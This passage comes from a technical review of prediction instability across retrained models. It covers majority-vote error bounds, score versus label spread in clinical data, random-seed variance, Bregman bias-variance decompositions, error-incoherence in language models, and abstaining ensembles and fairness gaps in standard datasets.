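where the joint error is the probability that both models are wrong. Consider again the two groups whose ranking depended on the measure. In group A, 10% of the models dissent on every case. In group B, the models split evenly on 24% of the cases and are unanimous on the rest. If there is no noise and every majority is right, group A's error of 0.10 is half of 0.18 plus a joint error of 0.01. Group B's error of 0.12 is half of 0.12 plus a joint error of 0.06. Group A's models make more of their mistakes on different people.

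Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, go further and use disagreement to limit the majority vote's error. If d is the average pairwise disagreement and the average error e is below one half, then

majority-vote error ≤ 1 − (1 − 2e)² / (1 − 2d)

The limit is 0 for group A and 0.24 for group B. Both limits are exact here, because Germain and colleagues count a tied vote as an error and 24% of group B's cases are tied. For a given average error, more disagreement lowers the limit, since models that err on different cases can outvote each other's mistakes. Disagreement can also be estimated from unlabeled cases, which are often much easier to collect.

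### The case for keeping a reference point

Neither result shows how much error the fluctuation causes. If 30% of the models are right about a case, the error is 0.70, of which the split attributes 0.21 to disagreement and 0.49 to joint error. If the fluctuation were removed by making every model follow the majority, the error would rise to 1 rather than fall to 0.49. The error without fluctuation depends on which prediction the models settle on, so calculating it requires a reference point. James's variance effect compares the actual error with the error at that reference point, and no purely pairwise measure can replace it.

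How a classifier is deployed often determines which prediction to use as the reference. If a hospital uses the majority vote of 101 models, each patient receives that vote, so it is a relevant reference even if it could be called arbitrary. The near-tie objection is also somewhat weaker here, because one vote can change the ensemble's decision for a patient and change its error from 0 to 1.

But a deployed ensemble's vote also varies across retrainings. Suppose the correct class has p = 0.55. A single model is wrong 45% of the time, and the vote of 101 models is wrong 16% of the time. The theory's main prediction is the vote of infinitely many models, which is never wrong here. An analyst who uses it to forecast the benefit of a 101-model ensemble will overestimate the benefit in close cases. Evenly split cases get no benefit from voting, which is why Cooper and colleagues say that voting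 alone can't overcome arbitrariness.

If the organisation deploys a different rule, the reference should follow that rule. For example, an ensemble that takes a plain majority of its models' labels would predict class 0 in the 70–31 case even with unequal costs, so class 0 is the right reference there, even if Domingos's definition selects class 1. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk assigned by any model in a set of similarly accurate ones. They prefer this to an ensemble, which is harder to interpret, and to choosing at random, which people affected by such decisions tend to dislike. Under their policy, the natural measure is the share of models that would have assigned a higher risk. The two-class formula remains valid with this reference because its proof works with either class as the reference.

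### Checks to run

Vote margins show how much the bias estimate depends on near ties. With 101 models and two classes, a vote of 41 to 60 for class 1 does not differ significantly from an even split in a binomial test at the 5% level, so the analyst should count the test cases in that range. If 8% of cases are there, changing their main predictions could move the average bias by up to 8 percentage points under zero-one loss, even though the error rate would hardly change. A 3-point difference in bias between two classifiers would then mean little. With unequal costs, the near ties lie around the vote threshold, C01/(C01 + C10), instead of one half.

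*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* combines the ensemble's margin with how much each model's output changes under small changes to the input, and uses both to decide which predictions a person should review. The experiments compared small ensembles with an approximation to the average over all eligible models. The small ensembles typically sent fewer correct predictions to reviewers but let more wrong ones through, so an analyst who sets a review threshold with a small ensemble should expect to miss some errors.

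To test how stable the main predictions are, the analyst can draw 101 new replicates from the same training rows, train again, and count the test cases whose majority changed. Splitting the original 101 models into two halves avoids retraining, but it overstates the instability because each half has only about 50 votes. The analyst should also recalculate bias and net variance for each run. If the error rates of two runs agree to within 0.2 points but their biases differ by 3 points, near ties are the likely cause. Fresh data would usually change more majorities than a rerun does, because both runs resample the same dataset. Running the procedure separately on two disjoint halves of the training rows gives some idea of how many more.

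The analyst should report both the minority's share and pairwise disagreement, along with the number of models, the costs and the decision threshold. The choice of measure affects the conclusion only if the two measures rank two models differently, and it should then depend on how the models will be used. When costs are unequal, the analyst should also state which class served as the reference for any variance measured from a main prediction, because the same 101 votes could give a variance of 0.31 or 2.08.

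## Measuring the spread of scores instead of labels

The measures in the preceding sections use labels, which show only which side of the threshold a score falls on. Suppose half of the retrained models score a loan applicant at 0.49 and the other half at 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, two randomly drawn models give this applicant different labels half the time, the maximum for two classes, even though the scores barely differ. A second applicant gets 0.55 from half the models and 0.95 from the rest. Every model gives this applicant the same label, but the variance of the scores is 0.04, 400 times the first applicant's 0.0001.

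Whether to measure the spread of labels or of scores depends on how people use the output. A lender that only approves or refuses loans uses the label, while a doctor who discusses a patient's risk of dying uses the score. Clinical researchers therefore often measure the spread of scores.

### From scores to flips

Two models disagree about a case exactly when the threshold lies between their scores. The first applicant's label can therefore flip only at thresholds between 0.49 and 0.51, but the second's can flip at any threshold between 0.55 and 0.95. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, pairwise disagreement equals the average absolute difference between two models' scores, which is 0.01 for the first applicant and 0.20 for the second. This average is useful if the threshold is still undecided or will vary between users.

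At a fixed threshold t, the position of the scores matters as much as their spread. If a case's scores are normally distributed across retrained models with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the vote share is

p = Φ((μ − t)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Pairwise disagreement, 2p(1 − p), then depends only on how many standard deviations separate the mean from the threshold. With a mean of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, it is 0.04 if σ is 0.05 and 0.27 if σ is 0.10. With the mean exactly on the threshold, it is 0.50 whatever σ is. A larger training set usually reduces σ, which does nothing for that last person but narrows the range of people whose labels are at risk.

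### A hundred retrainings on simulated and clinical data

Elizabeth Miller and Jeffrey Blume measured the spread of both scores and decisions in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*. They trained each type of model 100 times and applied all 100 versions to the same 10,000 test cases. They measured the spread of scores as the width of the interval that holds the middle 95% of a case's 100 scores, and the spread of decisions as the flip rate, which is another name for pairwise disagreement.

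Miller and Blume simulated data with five features, only three of which affected the outcome, and used a decision threshold near 0.53. They compared several models, including a logistic regression with 6 parameters and a neural network with two hidden layers and 33,841 parameters. With 500 fresh training cases per model, the average accuracies of these two were 73.4% and 73.0%, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either. The table shows how much the models' predictions varied. Because the data were simulated, Miller and Blume could group the test cases by true risk.

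| True risk | Interval width, logistic regression | Interval width, network | Flip rate, logistic regression | Flip rate, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.3 | 0.223 | 0.411 | 0.000 | 0.022 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 0.250 | 0.469 | 0.026 | 0.127 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 0.260 | 0.491 | 0.304 | 0.398 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.259 | 0.490 | 0.313 | 0.404 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.224 | 0.391 | 0.001 | 0.023 |

The interval widths change slowly from row to row, whereas nearly all the flips occur close to the threshold. For people with a true risk of 0.7 to 0.8, the network's scores spread over 0.391, but only 2.3% of pairs disagree on the label. For people at 0.5 to 0.6, the logistic regression's scores spread over a narrower 0.259, but 31.3% of pairs disagree. The size of the gap between the models also depends on the measure. At a true risk of 0.4 to 0.5, the network's interval is 89% wider than the logistic regression's, but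 its flip rate is only 31% higher, partly because true pairwise disagreement can't exceed 0.5.

With 5,000 training cases, the two measures rank two models in opposite orders. In the 0.4 to 0.5 band, the two-layer network had an interval width of 0.154 and a flip rate of 0.155. A logistic regression that also used squares and products of the features had a narrower interval, 0.130, but a higher flip rate, 0.168.

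For the clinical test, Miller and Blume used the GUSTO-I heart-attack data, in which 7% of patients died within 30 days, and set the treatment threshold at 0.07. A logistic regression with 9 parameters and a network with 34,381 again performed about equally well on average. The network's scores varied most among patients with high predicted risk, far above the threshold. If a patient's predicted risk ranges from 0.25 to 0.55 across retrained models, it is always above 0.07, so retraining never changes the treatment decision. A smaller range, from 0.05 to 0.09, can change the decision because it crosses the threshold.

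Miller and Blume add that large swings in a high-risk patient's estimate can still undermine a doctor's confidence in the model. The swings would also matter if a hospital ranked patients by score, for example to allocate intensive-care beds, because a ranking has no single threshold.

### Do random seeds matter as much as the data?

Miller and Blume also retrained each model on one fixed training set, changing only the random seed. They conclude that, for the neural networks, changing the seed caused about as much variation as drawing new training data. The widths in their tables for people with a true risk of 0.4 to 0.5 don't support that conclusion.

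| Model | Training cases | Width, new training data | Width, new seeds only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network | 500 | 0.389 | 0.107 | 28% |
| Two-layer network | 500 | 0.491 | 0.137 | 28% |
| One-layer network | 5,000 | 0.128 | 0.069 | 54% |
| Two-layer network | 5,000 | 0.154 | 0.093 | 60% |
| Logistic regression, stochastic optimiser | 500 | 0.240 | 0.083 | 35% |
| Logistic regression, stochastic optimiser | 5,000 | 0.114 | 0.105 | 92% |

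The other risk bands look similar. The networks' ratios range from 10% to 28% with 500 training cases and from 54% to 65% with 5,000. The flip rates differ even more. In the 0.4 to 0.5 band with 500 cases, the two networks' flip rates were 0.076 and 0.062 when only the seed changed, compared with 0.369 and 0.398 with new data.

The ratios could be higher, because Miller and Blume don't state whether the runs with new data also used new seeds. If they did, the widths in the third column already include the effect of the seeds, and the effect of the data alone is smaller. Assuming the variances of the two effects add, the seed-only widths with 5,000 cases would be 64% and 76% of the data-only widths. With 500 cases, the ratios would still be only about 29%.

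The claim is closest to true for a logistic regression with 6 parameters, although Miller and Blume attribute the problem to models with far more parameters than training cases. The stochastic optimiser adjusts this model using small random batches of training rows. When Miller and Blume fitted the same kind of regression with a deterministic optimiser, changing the seed had no effect. The penalised regression has only one best solution, so the variation must come from runs that ended at slightly different distances from it. An analyst can remove that variation by choosing a better optimiser, without changing the type of model.

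Seeds become relatively more important as the training set grows. When it grew from 500 to 5,000 cases, the networks' widths under new data fell by a factor of about 3, close to the √10 expected for an average, but their seed-only widths fell by a factor of only about 1.5. This fits Jain and Bates's finding, described earlier, that seeds outweighed data on large image datasets.

But a large training set doesn't guarantee that seeds will dominate. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Neal, Mittal and colleagues, 2018) used the crossed design, with 10 training sets and 10 seeds for each network size. On two sets of small photographs, the seed component shrank as the networks became wider, and in the widest networks most of the variance came from the data. The networks had a single hidden layer, and training generally continued long after they classified every training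 case correctly. Other networks could well behave differently, so an analyst who needs to know which source matters more has to measure both.

### What changing the seed does to individual cases

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths, changing only the seed. With the longest training, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.15 percentage points. Yet one test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%.

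The overall accuracy is stable because the networks' errors on different images are almost independent. Both of those images were right in 21.8% of runs, and multiplying the two rates gives 22.0%. If εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong, independence implies that the variance of the accuracy over n images is

(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For the 10,000 test images, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost exactly what Jordan observed. By the same formula, a standard deviation of 0.145 points requires εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) to average 0.021, so on about 4.2% of the images, or 420, one of two networks is right and the other is wrong. Their total scores typically differ by only about 20 images.

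Picking a seed that scored well doesn't help either. Jordan ranked the runs by accuracy on half of the test images, and the top quarter did only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

Researchers have also studied which part of the seed matters most. Jordan lists studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether the starting weights or the order of the training data has more effect. One found that changing a single bit in the starting weights caused as much variation as changing everything. Jordan reproduced this result but found that it depends on how long training lasts.

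Two other studies support Bouthillier and colleagues' warning that separate effects don't add up to the total. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the final loss of a small language model over five runs per setting. The standard deviation was 0.0076 with new starting weights, 0.0072 with a new data order and 0.0082 with both. Independent effects would have given 0.0105, though five runs are too few for a firm conclusion. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, measured three sources of randomness separately, and the results implied a combined standard deviation of 0.50 in a standard measure of image quality. Varying all three together gave 0.44. Fixing one source may therefore remove less variation than its separate measurement suggests.

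### The Brier score and the Kullback-Leibler divergence

Working with scores also avoids the multipliers in Domingos's formula, provided the loss function is suited to probabilities. With two common loss functions of this kind, the expected loss is a plain sum of noise, bias and variance.

The Brier score is squared loss on the predicted probabilities, added up over the classes, so it splits as shown in the first section. With two classes, both contribute the same amount, so the figures below count only class 1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between a true probability q and a score f is

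q ln(q/f) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − f))

When the label is certain, this reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class, which is the loss that most neural-network classifiers minimise in training.

Under the Brier score, the central prediction is the arithmetic mean of the models' scores. Under the Kullback-Leibler divergence, it is a normalised geometric mean, which is the geometric mean of the models' probabilities for each class, divided by the total across classes so that the results add up to 1. If two equally likely models give class 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the arithmetic mean is 0.70. The geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671 for class 1 and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224 for class 0. These add up to 0.894, so the normalised geometric mean for class 1 is 0.671/0.894 = 0.75.

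If the label is 1 with probability 0.7, the expected loss splits as follows.

| | Brier score, class 1 | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Central prediction | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Noise | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| Bias | 0 | 0.006 |
| Variance | 0.040 | 0.112 |
| Expected loss | 0.250 | 0.729 |

The same two models are unbiased under one loss but slightly biased under the other, because the true probability matches only the arithmetic mean. The Kullback-Leibler variance is the negative logarithm of the total before normalising, −ln 0.894 = 0.112.

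The arithmetic mean wouldn't work as the centre for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, because the variance would then depend on the label. Replacing the two models with a constant prediction of 0.70, their arithmetic mean, lowers the expected loss by 0.043 if the label is 1 and by 0.294 if it is 0. A constant prediction of 0.75 lowers it by 0.112 for either label. Many ensembles average their members' probabilities arithmetically, however, so the Kullback-Leibler variance isn't exactly the amount by which such an ensemble lowers the loss.

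The two variances can also rank cases differently. Suppose half the models give one case a score of 0.3 and the rest give it 0.7, while a second case's scores are split evenly between 0.7 and 0.9999. The Brier variance is higher for the first case (0.040 against 0.022), but the Kullback-Leibler variance is higher for the second (0.172 against 0.087). The divergence between 70% and near certainty is large because a nearly certain prediction incurs an enormous loss when it is wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first case's label differs between models.

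### Why these losses split cleanly

Both losses are Bregman divergences. Take a strictly convex function F, one whose curve always bends upwards, and draw the tangent to it at y. The Bregman divergence D(x, y) is the height of the curve above that tangent at x:

D(x, y) = F(x) − F(y) − F′(y)(x − y)

If F(x) = x², this is the squared difference. If F(x) = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x), it is the two-class Kullback-Leibler divergence.

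David Pfau's *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* gives a short proof that all such losses split cleanly. Let S be the score from a randomly drawn model and y the label. Choose the central prediction c so that F′(c) equals the average of F′(S). Writing out the two divergences and subtracting gives

D(y, S) − D(c, S) = F(y) − F(c) − F′(S)(y − c)

Averaging over the models turns F′(S) into F′(c), and the right-hand side becomes D(y, c). Therefore

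E[D(y, S)] = D(y, c) + E[D(c, S)]

The last term, the variance, doesn't contain the label. A similar step splits D(y, c) into noise and bias when the label is random. Pfau first circulated the proof in 2013 and credits earlier researchers with essentially the same result.

The proof also shows why there are two kinds of mean. For the squared difference, F′(x) is 2x, so averaging F′ gives the arithmetic mean. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, F′(x) is the logarithm of the odds. Scores of 0.9 and 0.5 correspond to odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. The midpoint of these odds on a logarithmic scale is 3 to 1, which corresponds to a score of 0.75.

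Heskes proved the converse mentioned in the first section, that only Bregman-type losses split this way, up to a reversible change of variables. He shifts the models' predictions slightly while holding the central prediction, and so the bias, constant. The expected loss and the variance must then change by the same amount for every possible label, which only Bregman-type losses allow. Squared distance, up to such a change of variables, is therefore the only symmetric loss that splits cleanly, which rules out absolute loss.

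The theorem assumes a continuous loss, so it doesn't cover zero-one loss, but the examples in earlier sections show that the terms for zero-one loss don't add up either.

Being a Bregman divergence isn't always enough after a change of variables, because probabilities must add up to 1. Heskes shows that the ordinary and reversed Kullback-Leibler divergences still work under this constraint, but a family of losses between them doesn't. He also repeats the practical objection that the central prediction may be one that no single model could make. For instance, the average of several one-split decision trees is usually not a one-split tree.

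Some classifiers produce a raw score that isn't a probability. Wood, Mu and Brown (2022), in *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses*, studied losses that depend only on the raw score multiplied by a label of −1 or +1. With the average raw score as the centre, the variance is independent of the label only if the slopes of the loss at v and −v add up to the same constant for every v. Logistic loss meets this condition, but the exponential loss used in the boosting algorithm AdaBoost doesn't.

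### The same arithmetic without retraining

Hägele and colleagues applied these decompositions to the repeated answers of fixed language models, to find out whether a model's failures come from consistently doing the wrong thing or from erratic behaviour. Using models released in 2025, they varied the set of worked examples placed before the question and the random sampling that produces an answer. For two multiple-choice benchmarks, they used 10 sets of examples and 3 answers for each. On coding and safety tasks, they repeated the same prompt. They call these sources of variation "test-time randomness".

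Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = sum of the variances over all questions / sum of the errors over all questions

If a model gives the correct option in a two-option question a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half, its variance under the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.112 and its error is 0.399, so its error-incoherence is 0.112/0.399, or 28%. If the other option is correct, with the same probabilities, the variance is unchanged but the error is larger, so error-incoherence falls to 7%.

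Hägele and colleagues don't calculate such a ratio under zero-one loss, because variance can lower the error and the bias and variance terms don't simply sum to it. They describe the multiplier on the variance as either 1 or −1. That is correct for two answer options, but their benchmarks have four, so the multiplier can be anywhere between −1 and 0 when the most common answer is wrong.

In the Kullback-Leibler version, the loss becomes infinite if an answer gives the correct option a probability of zero. Hägele and colleagues prevent this by adding 10⁻¹² to every probability and rescaling. If two answers each put all their probability on a different one of two options, the variance is 13.1 with this constant but 6.2 with 10⁻⁶. Analysts who use this measure on extreme probabilities should check whether their results change with the constant. Hägele and colleagues found the same overall patterns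 with the Brier score, which doesn't need this correction.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning. Long reasoning usually means a hard question, and *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments leave the conclusion underdetermined. Hägele and colleagues partly address this by comparing longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Model size had no uniform effect. In one family of models, the larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions but at least as incoherent as the smaller ones on the hardest questions, though that last trend was noisy.

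*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects to using a ratio at all. By that measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is 99.9% incoherent although it hardly ever goes wrong, and a rock is perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that having a model with those figures would still put us in a much better position. The example shows at least that readers need the total error alongside the ratio.

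The variance in this study can't be compared with the variance from retraining. It would be zero for a model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt, even if retraining produced a very different model. A study of one model also counts that model's peculiarities as bias. Suppose two equally likely retrained models give the correct answer average probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. Under squared loss, if each model is studied alone, their squared biases are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. Across retrainings, the average probability is 0.75, so the squared bias is 0.0625. The remaining 0.0225 is variance between the models, which can't be measured from one model's repeated answers.

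## Comparing groups and deciding when to abstain

Retraining can change more predictions in one group than in another. If a lender's models agree about nearly every male applicant but disagree about many female applicants, more women get a decision that depends on which model the lender happened to train, even if both groups have the same error rate. Cooper and colleagues looked for such differences in the datasets fairness researchers use most. They found a great deal of instability and concluded that most of the datasets are close to fair once an analyst accounts for that instability. Their tables support the finding about instability better than the conclusion about fairness.

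### How unstable predictions are in each group

The study covered COMPAS, two credit datasets, 2017 mortgage applications from New York and Texas, and several tasks based on US census records. One census task, Old Adult, has 30,162 records and involves predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The largest dataset, the Texas mortgages, has 576,978 records. Cooper and colleagues trained logistic regressions, decision trees and random forests by the bootstrap procedure described earlier, with 5 train/test splits instead of 10 for the larger datasets. They excluded sex, race and ethnicity from the models' inputs and used them only to divide the test cases into two groups.

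With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, including the nearly one-quarter with almost evenly split votes. The distributions of self-consistency for white and non-white people were almost identical. On Old Adult, most cases had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions for men were less stable than those for women.

To compare two groups at every level of self-consistency at once, Cooper and colleagues use the Wasserstein-1 distance. Let F₀(κ) and F₁(κ) be the shares of the two groups with a self-consistency of at most κ. The distance is the area between the two curves:

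W₁ = ∫ |F₀(κ) − F₁(κ)| dκ

With 101 models, self-consistency can take only 51 values, one for each possible size of the minority vote from 0 to 50. Cooper and colleagues average the gap between the curves across these values. With random forests, the average gap is 0.007 for COMPAS and 0.127 for Old Adult. On Old Adult, the shares of men and women below a given level of self-consistency therefore differ by 12.7 percentage points on average.

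This average differs from the area between the curves. Self-consistency runs from about 0.5 to 1, so two curves 12.7 points apart everywhere would enclose an area of only 0.064. The average also gives extra weight to unstable cases, because 36 of the 51 values lie below 0.75. Computing the distance with standard software will therefore usually give a different number, which isn't comparable with the published ones.

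The disparity depends on the classifier as well as the data. The Old Adult figure is 0.139 with decision trees but 0.021 with logistic regression.

Groups can also differ in stability simply because they contain different proportions of hard cases. In one of the chemistry datasets in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, 30% of the molecules belonged to the rarer class. Pairs of models disagreed on 25.1% of those molecules and on 8.2% of the rest. If two groups both had these rates, but the rarer class made up 10% of one group and 30% of the other, their average disagreements would be 9.9% and 13.3%. An analyst who finds a difference between groups should therefore compare them again within each true label.

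### An ensemble that abstains

Cooper and colleagues propose an ensemble that abstains when its members disagree too much. In its simple form, 101 models trained on bootstrap replicates vote on each case. If the case's self-consistency is at least 0.75, the ensemble outputs the majority label. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the decision to someone else.

In the two-stage form, called super ensembling, each of the 101 voters is itself a bagged ensemble, so its predictions vary less than a single model's. To build each voter, the analyst draws a replicate and bags 51 models trained on further replicates drawn from it (fewer for the large datasets). The analyst then applies the 0.75 threshold to the 101 votes. On COMPAS with random forests, the abstention rate fell from 54% in the simple form to 11% in the two-stage form, but this required training 5,151 random forests per split instead of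 101. Averaging the models' scores instead of counting their votes made little difference.

On Old Adult, a single random forest had an average error rate of 17%. The error rate was 8% on cases where the simple ensemble made a prediction and 14% on cases where the two-stage ensemble did. It was close to 40% on cases where the simple ensemble abstained.

The fall from 17% to 8% overstates the improvement, because the ensemble leaves out the hardest cases. It abstained on about 23% of the test set. If those cases keep their 40% error rate, the overall error is

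0.77 × 8% + 0.23 × 40% = 15%

The two-stage ensemble abstained on only about 4% of cases. Even if it would have been wrong on half of those, its overall error would also be about 15%. So the two forms are about equally accurate over the whole test set and differ mainly in how many cases they leave undecided. Any further gain in accuracy depends on who decides those cases. With the simple form, a caseworker who gets about 30% of them wrong would bring the overall error down to 13%.

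Abstaining also raises self-consistency by construction, because Cooper and colleagues count an abstention as agreeing with either label. An ensemble that abstained on everyone would have a perfect score. Suppose that, of 100 ensembles that can abstain, 40 output class 1 for a given case, 40 output class 0 and 20 abstain. The self-consistency is 1 − 2 × 40 × 40/(100 × 99) = 0.68. If an abstention counts as a third output, as it does for the selective ensembles discussed earlier, the agreement is 0.35. Cooper and colleagues report that when they bootstrapped their whole ensemble once more, nearly every case had a self-consistency of 1. That result doesn't show whether the ensembles would abstain on the same people each time.

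### Do the gaps between groups disappear?

Cooper and colleagues judge fairness mainly by comparing error rates. They define the false-positive rate in the usual way, as the share of people with label 0 who get prediction 1, and the false-negative rate as the share of people with label 1 who get prediction 0. But in their tables, each group's two rates add up to its total error rate, which is possible only if the denominator for both is the whole group.

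The denominator used for the false negative rate can change which group appears worse off. Among 100 women in Old Adult, about 11.4 are high earners, and the average random forest misses 5.3 of them. Among 100 men, about 31.7 are high earners, and it misses 11.6. As a share of the whole group, men have more false negatives, by 6.3 points. But the model misses 46% of the high-earning women and only 37% of the high-earning men, so women are worse off by about 10 points under the usual definition, which divides by the number of high earners.

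The table gives both versions of the gap, in percentage points. The usual rates are calculated from the published error rates and the published share of each group that gets prediction 1. The COMPAS figures are for logistic regression, and the others are for random forests.

| Dataset and error | Denominator | Single models | Simple ensemble | Two-stage ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Adult, false negatives | Whole group | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
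| Old Adult, false negatives | High earners | 10 | 17 | 10 |
| COMPAS, false positives | Whole group | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| COMPAS, false positives | People who did not reoffend | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| New York mortgages, false negatives | Whole group | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| New York mortgages, false negatives | Approved applicants | 2 | 1 | 4 |

For single models on the New York data, the paper's main text mistakenly gives the false-negative gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic applicants as 0.7, which is the false-positive gap. The appendix gives the false-negative gap as 0.4.

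Cooper and colleagues note that their low single-digit gaps are much smaller than those in earlier research, and they attribute the difference to variance in the individual models that other researchers trained. Part of the discrepancy comes from the denominator used to calculate the rates. Among people in COMPAS who did not reoffend, the false-positive rate averaged over all the models was about 29% for non-white people and about 21% for white people, so this gap isn't an accident of one model.

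A gap could look small in this study because the average gap was small to begin with, because voting reduced it, or because abstaining removed the cases that cause it. By Cooper and colleagues' measure, the COMPAS and New York gaps were already small for single models. Neither ensemble reduced the New York gap, and on COMPAS the simple ensemble increased it. With random forests on COMPAS, the gap grew from 2.0 to 3.2 with the simple ensemble and to 4.5 with the two-stage one. The ensembles therefore explain little of the near-fairness in these datasets.

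The gap in error between men and women is larger on Old Adult. Chen and colleagues (2018) extended Domingos's decomposition to groups, splitting a difference in error into differences in noise, bias and variance. Voting can remove only the part due to variance. The two-stage ensemble, which relies mostly on voting, reduced the gap in total error from 12.2 points to 10.7. Logistic regression's predictions hardly fluctuate on this dataset, yet its error rates for the two groups still differ by 11.3 points, which confirms that variance explains little of the gap.

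The simple ensemble cut the gap in total error much further, to 6.5 points, but mostly by abstaining. Suppose group A has 80 stable cases with a 10% error rate and 20 unstable cases with a 50% error rate, for a total of 18 errors. Group B has 95 stable and 5 unstable cases with the same two error rates, for a total of 12. If the ensemble abstains on the unstable cases, both groups have an error rate of 10% and the 6-point gap disappears. But no prediction has improved, and 20 people in group A still have no decision, compared with 5 in group B.

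To separate these contributions, an analyst can calculate the gap for single models and for the majority vote, both on all the test cases and on only those where the ensemble doesn't abstain. Comparing single models with the vote on all cases isolates the effect of voting, while comparing single models' results on all cases with their results on the retained cases isolates the effect of abstaining.

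Some gaps persist with ensembling. In a newer census task, predicting whether a Californian is employed, the false-positive rates of logistic regression differed by 8.1 points between women and men, for single models and for both ensembles. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this task and Old Adult as exceptions. Results on other fairness measures are also less reassuring. On COMPAS, the average logistic regression model predicted that 45.3% of non-white people and 30.8% of white people would reoffend. The simple ensemble widened this gap from 14.5 to 18.7 points.

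The German credit dataset is the smallest, with 690 rows after cleaning. With logistic regression, the simple ensemble's false-positive rates differed by 5.4 points between groups, but the women's rate alone had a standard deviation of 8.4 points across the ten splits. Cooper and colleagues call the groups statistically equivalent, but a dataset this small can't distinguish equal rates from moderately unequal ones.

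### The average gap and the gap of one model

A small average gap doesn't mean that each model has a small gap. Suppose the signed gap, group A's error rate minus group B's, is normally distributed across retrained models with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The average signed gap is zero, because models that favour A cancel those that favour B. But the average size of the gap is

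5 × √(2/π) = 4.0 points

and about a third of the models have a gap of more than 5 points in one direction or the other. Cooper and colleagues' figures for single models are differences between average error rates, so they describe the signed average. They say themselves that no individual model need attain it.

A spread of 5 points is plausible when a group is small. If the average pairwise disagreement in a group of 40 people is 0.2, then p(1 − p) averages 0.1. If each person's prediction varies independently across models, the group's error rate has a standard deviation of √(0.1/40), or 5 points. In a group of 4,000, the standard deviation would be 0.5 points.

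If the gaps have a spread of 5 points around zero, a researcher who trains ten models will typically find one with a gap of about 0.4 points and another with a gap of about 9. The researcher could use the first as evidence that the dataset is fair or the second as evidence that it isn't. A fairness method that does nothing can also appear to work, because if the researcher applies it to the model with the 9-point gap and retrains, the new model will usually have a smaller gap anyway. Cooper and colleagues argue convincingly that a study based on a few models can't reliably show that a dataset is unfair or that a method has made it fairer.

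Which average to report depends on what the organisation will deploy. If it will use one model, the analyst should report the average size of the gap, taking absolute values before averaging over models. If it will use an ensemble, the analyst should build several complete ensembles and measure the gap of each. Voting can reduce the typical gap even when it leaves the signed average unchanged. If it cuts the spread from 5 points to 1, the typical gap falls from 4 points to 0.8. Cooper and colleagues mention this advantage for the New York data, where the average gap comes from ensembles that someone could use.

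The margins printed beside the gaps don't measure the spread between single models. The COMPAS gap for single models is given as 2.1 ± 1.8 points, where the 1.8 measures how much the gap varies between ten splits, each averaged over 101 models. The appendix gives the same gap as 2.1 ± 0.0, apparently because the table subtracts one group's standard deviation from the other's. Both are 1.3 points, so the difference is zero, but that doesn't make the gap any more certain.

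### Unequal abstention

On Old Adult with random forests, the simple ensemble abstained on 28.4% of men and 11.2% of women, while the two-stage ensemble abstained on 5.4% and 2.0%. The difference fell from 17 percentage points to 3, and Cooper and colleagues describe the two-stage rates as more equal, but men were still more than twice as likely as women to get no prediction.

Part of the difference arises because men are more likely to be high earners, on whom the simple ensemble abstained more often. The published rates imply that it abstained on about 41% of high earners of either sex. Among lower earners, it abstained on about 23% of men and 7% of women, so something else made lower-earning men harder to classify than lower-earning women.

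Cooper and colleagues defend uneven abstention as arguably better than giving one group more arbitrary and less accurate predictions, and they add that it is uncommon in practice. But smaller differences appear in the mortgage data. In New York, the simple ensemble of random forests abstained on 35.6% of non-white applicants and 29.3% of white ones. In Texas, it abstained on 31.9% of Hispanic applicants and 25.7% of the others.

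Whether these differences are harmful depends on what happens after an abstention. If a qualified person reviews the application the same day, the applicant may be better off than with an arbitrary prediction. If the lender treats every abstention as a refusal, abstentions alone would lead the New York ensemble to refuse 6 percentage points more of the non-white applicants. An organisation using such an ensemble should record the delay and the final outcome for each group, since the error rate on the remaining cases excludes the people for whom the ensemble abstained.

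### Interventions that may add variance

Many fairness methods adjust the decision threshold for each group until the groups' error rates match. A person's label becomes less stable as the threshold moves closer to their average score and more stable as it moves away, so the overall effect on stability depends on how many people have scores near the new threshold. The threshold also changes between retrainings because the method estimates it from the data.

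Cooper and colleagues suggest reducing error first and applying fairness methods afterwards, but warn that the second step could reintroduce variance, a question they left to future work. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this problem in *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, showing that interventions tuned only for accuracy and group fairness can increase disagreement between models that score equally well on both.

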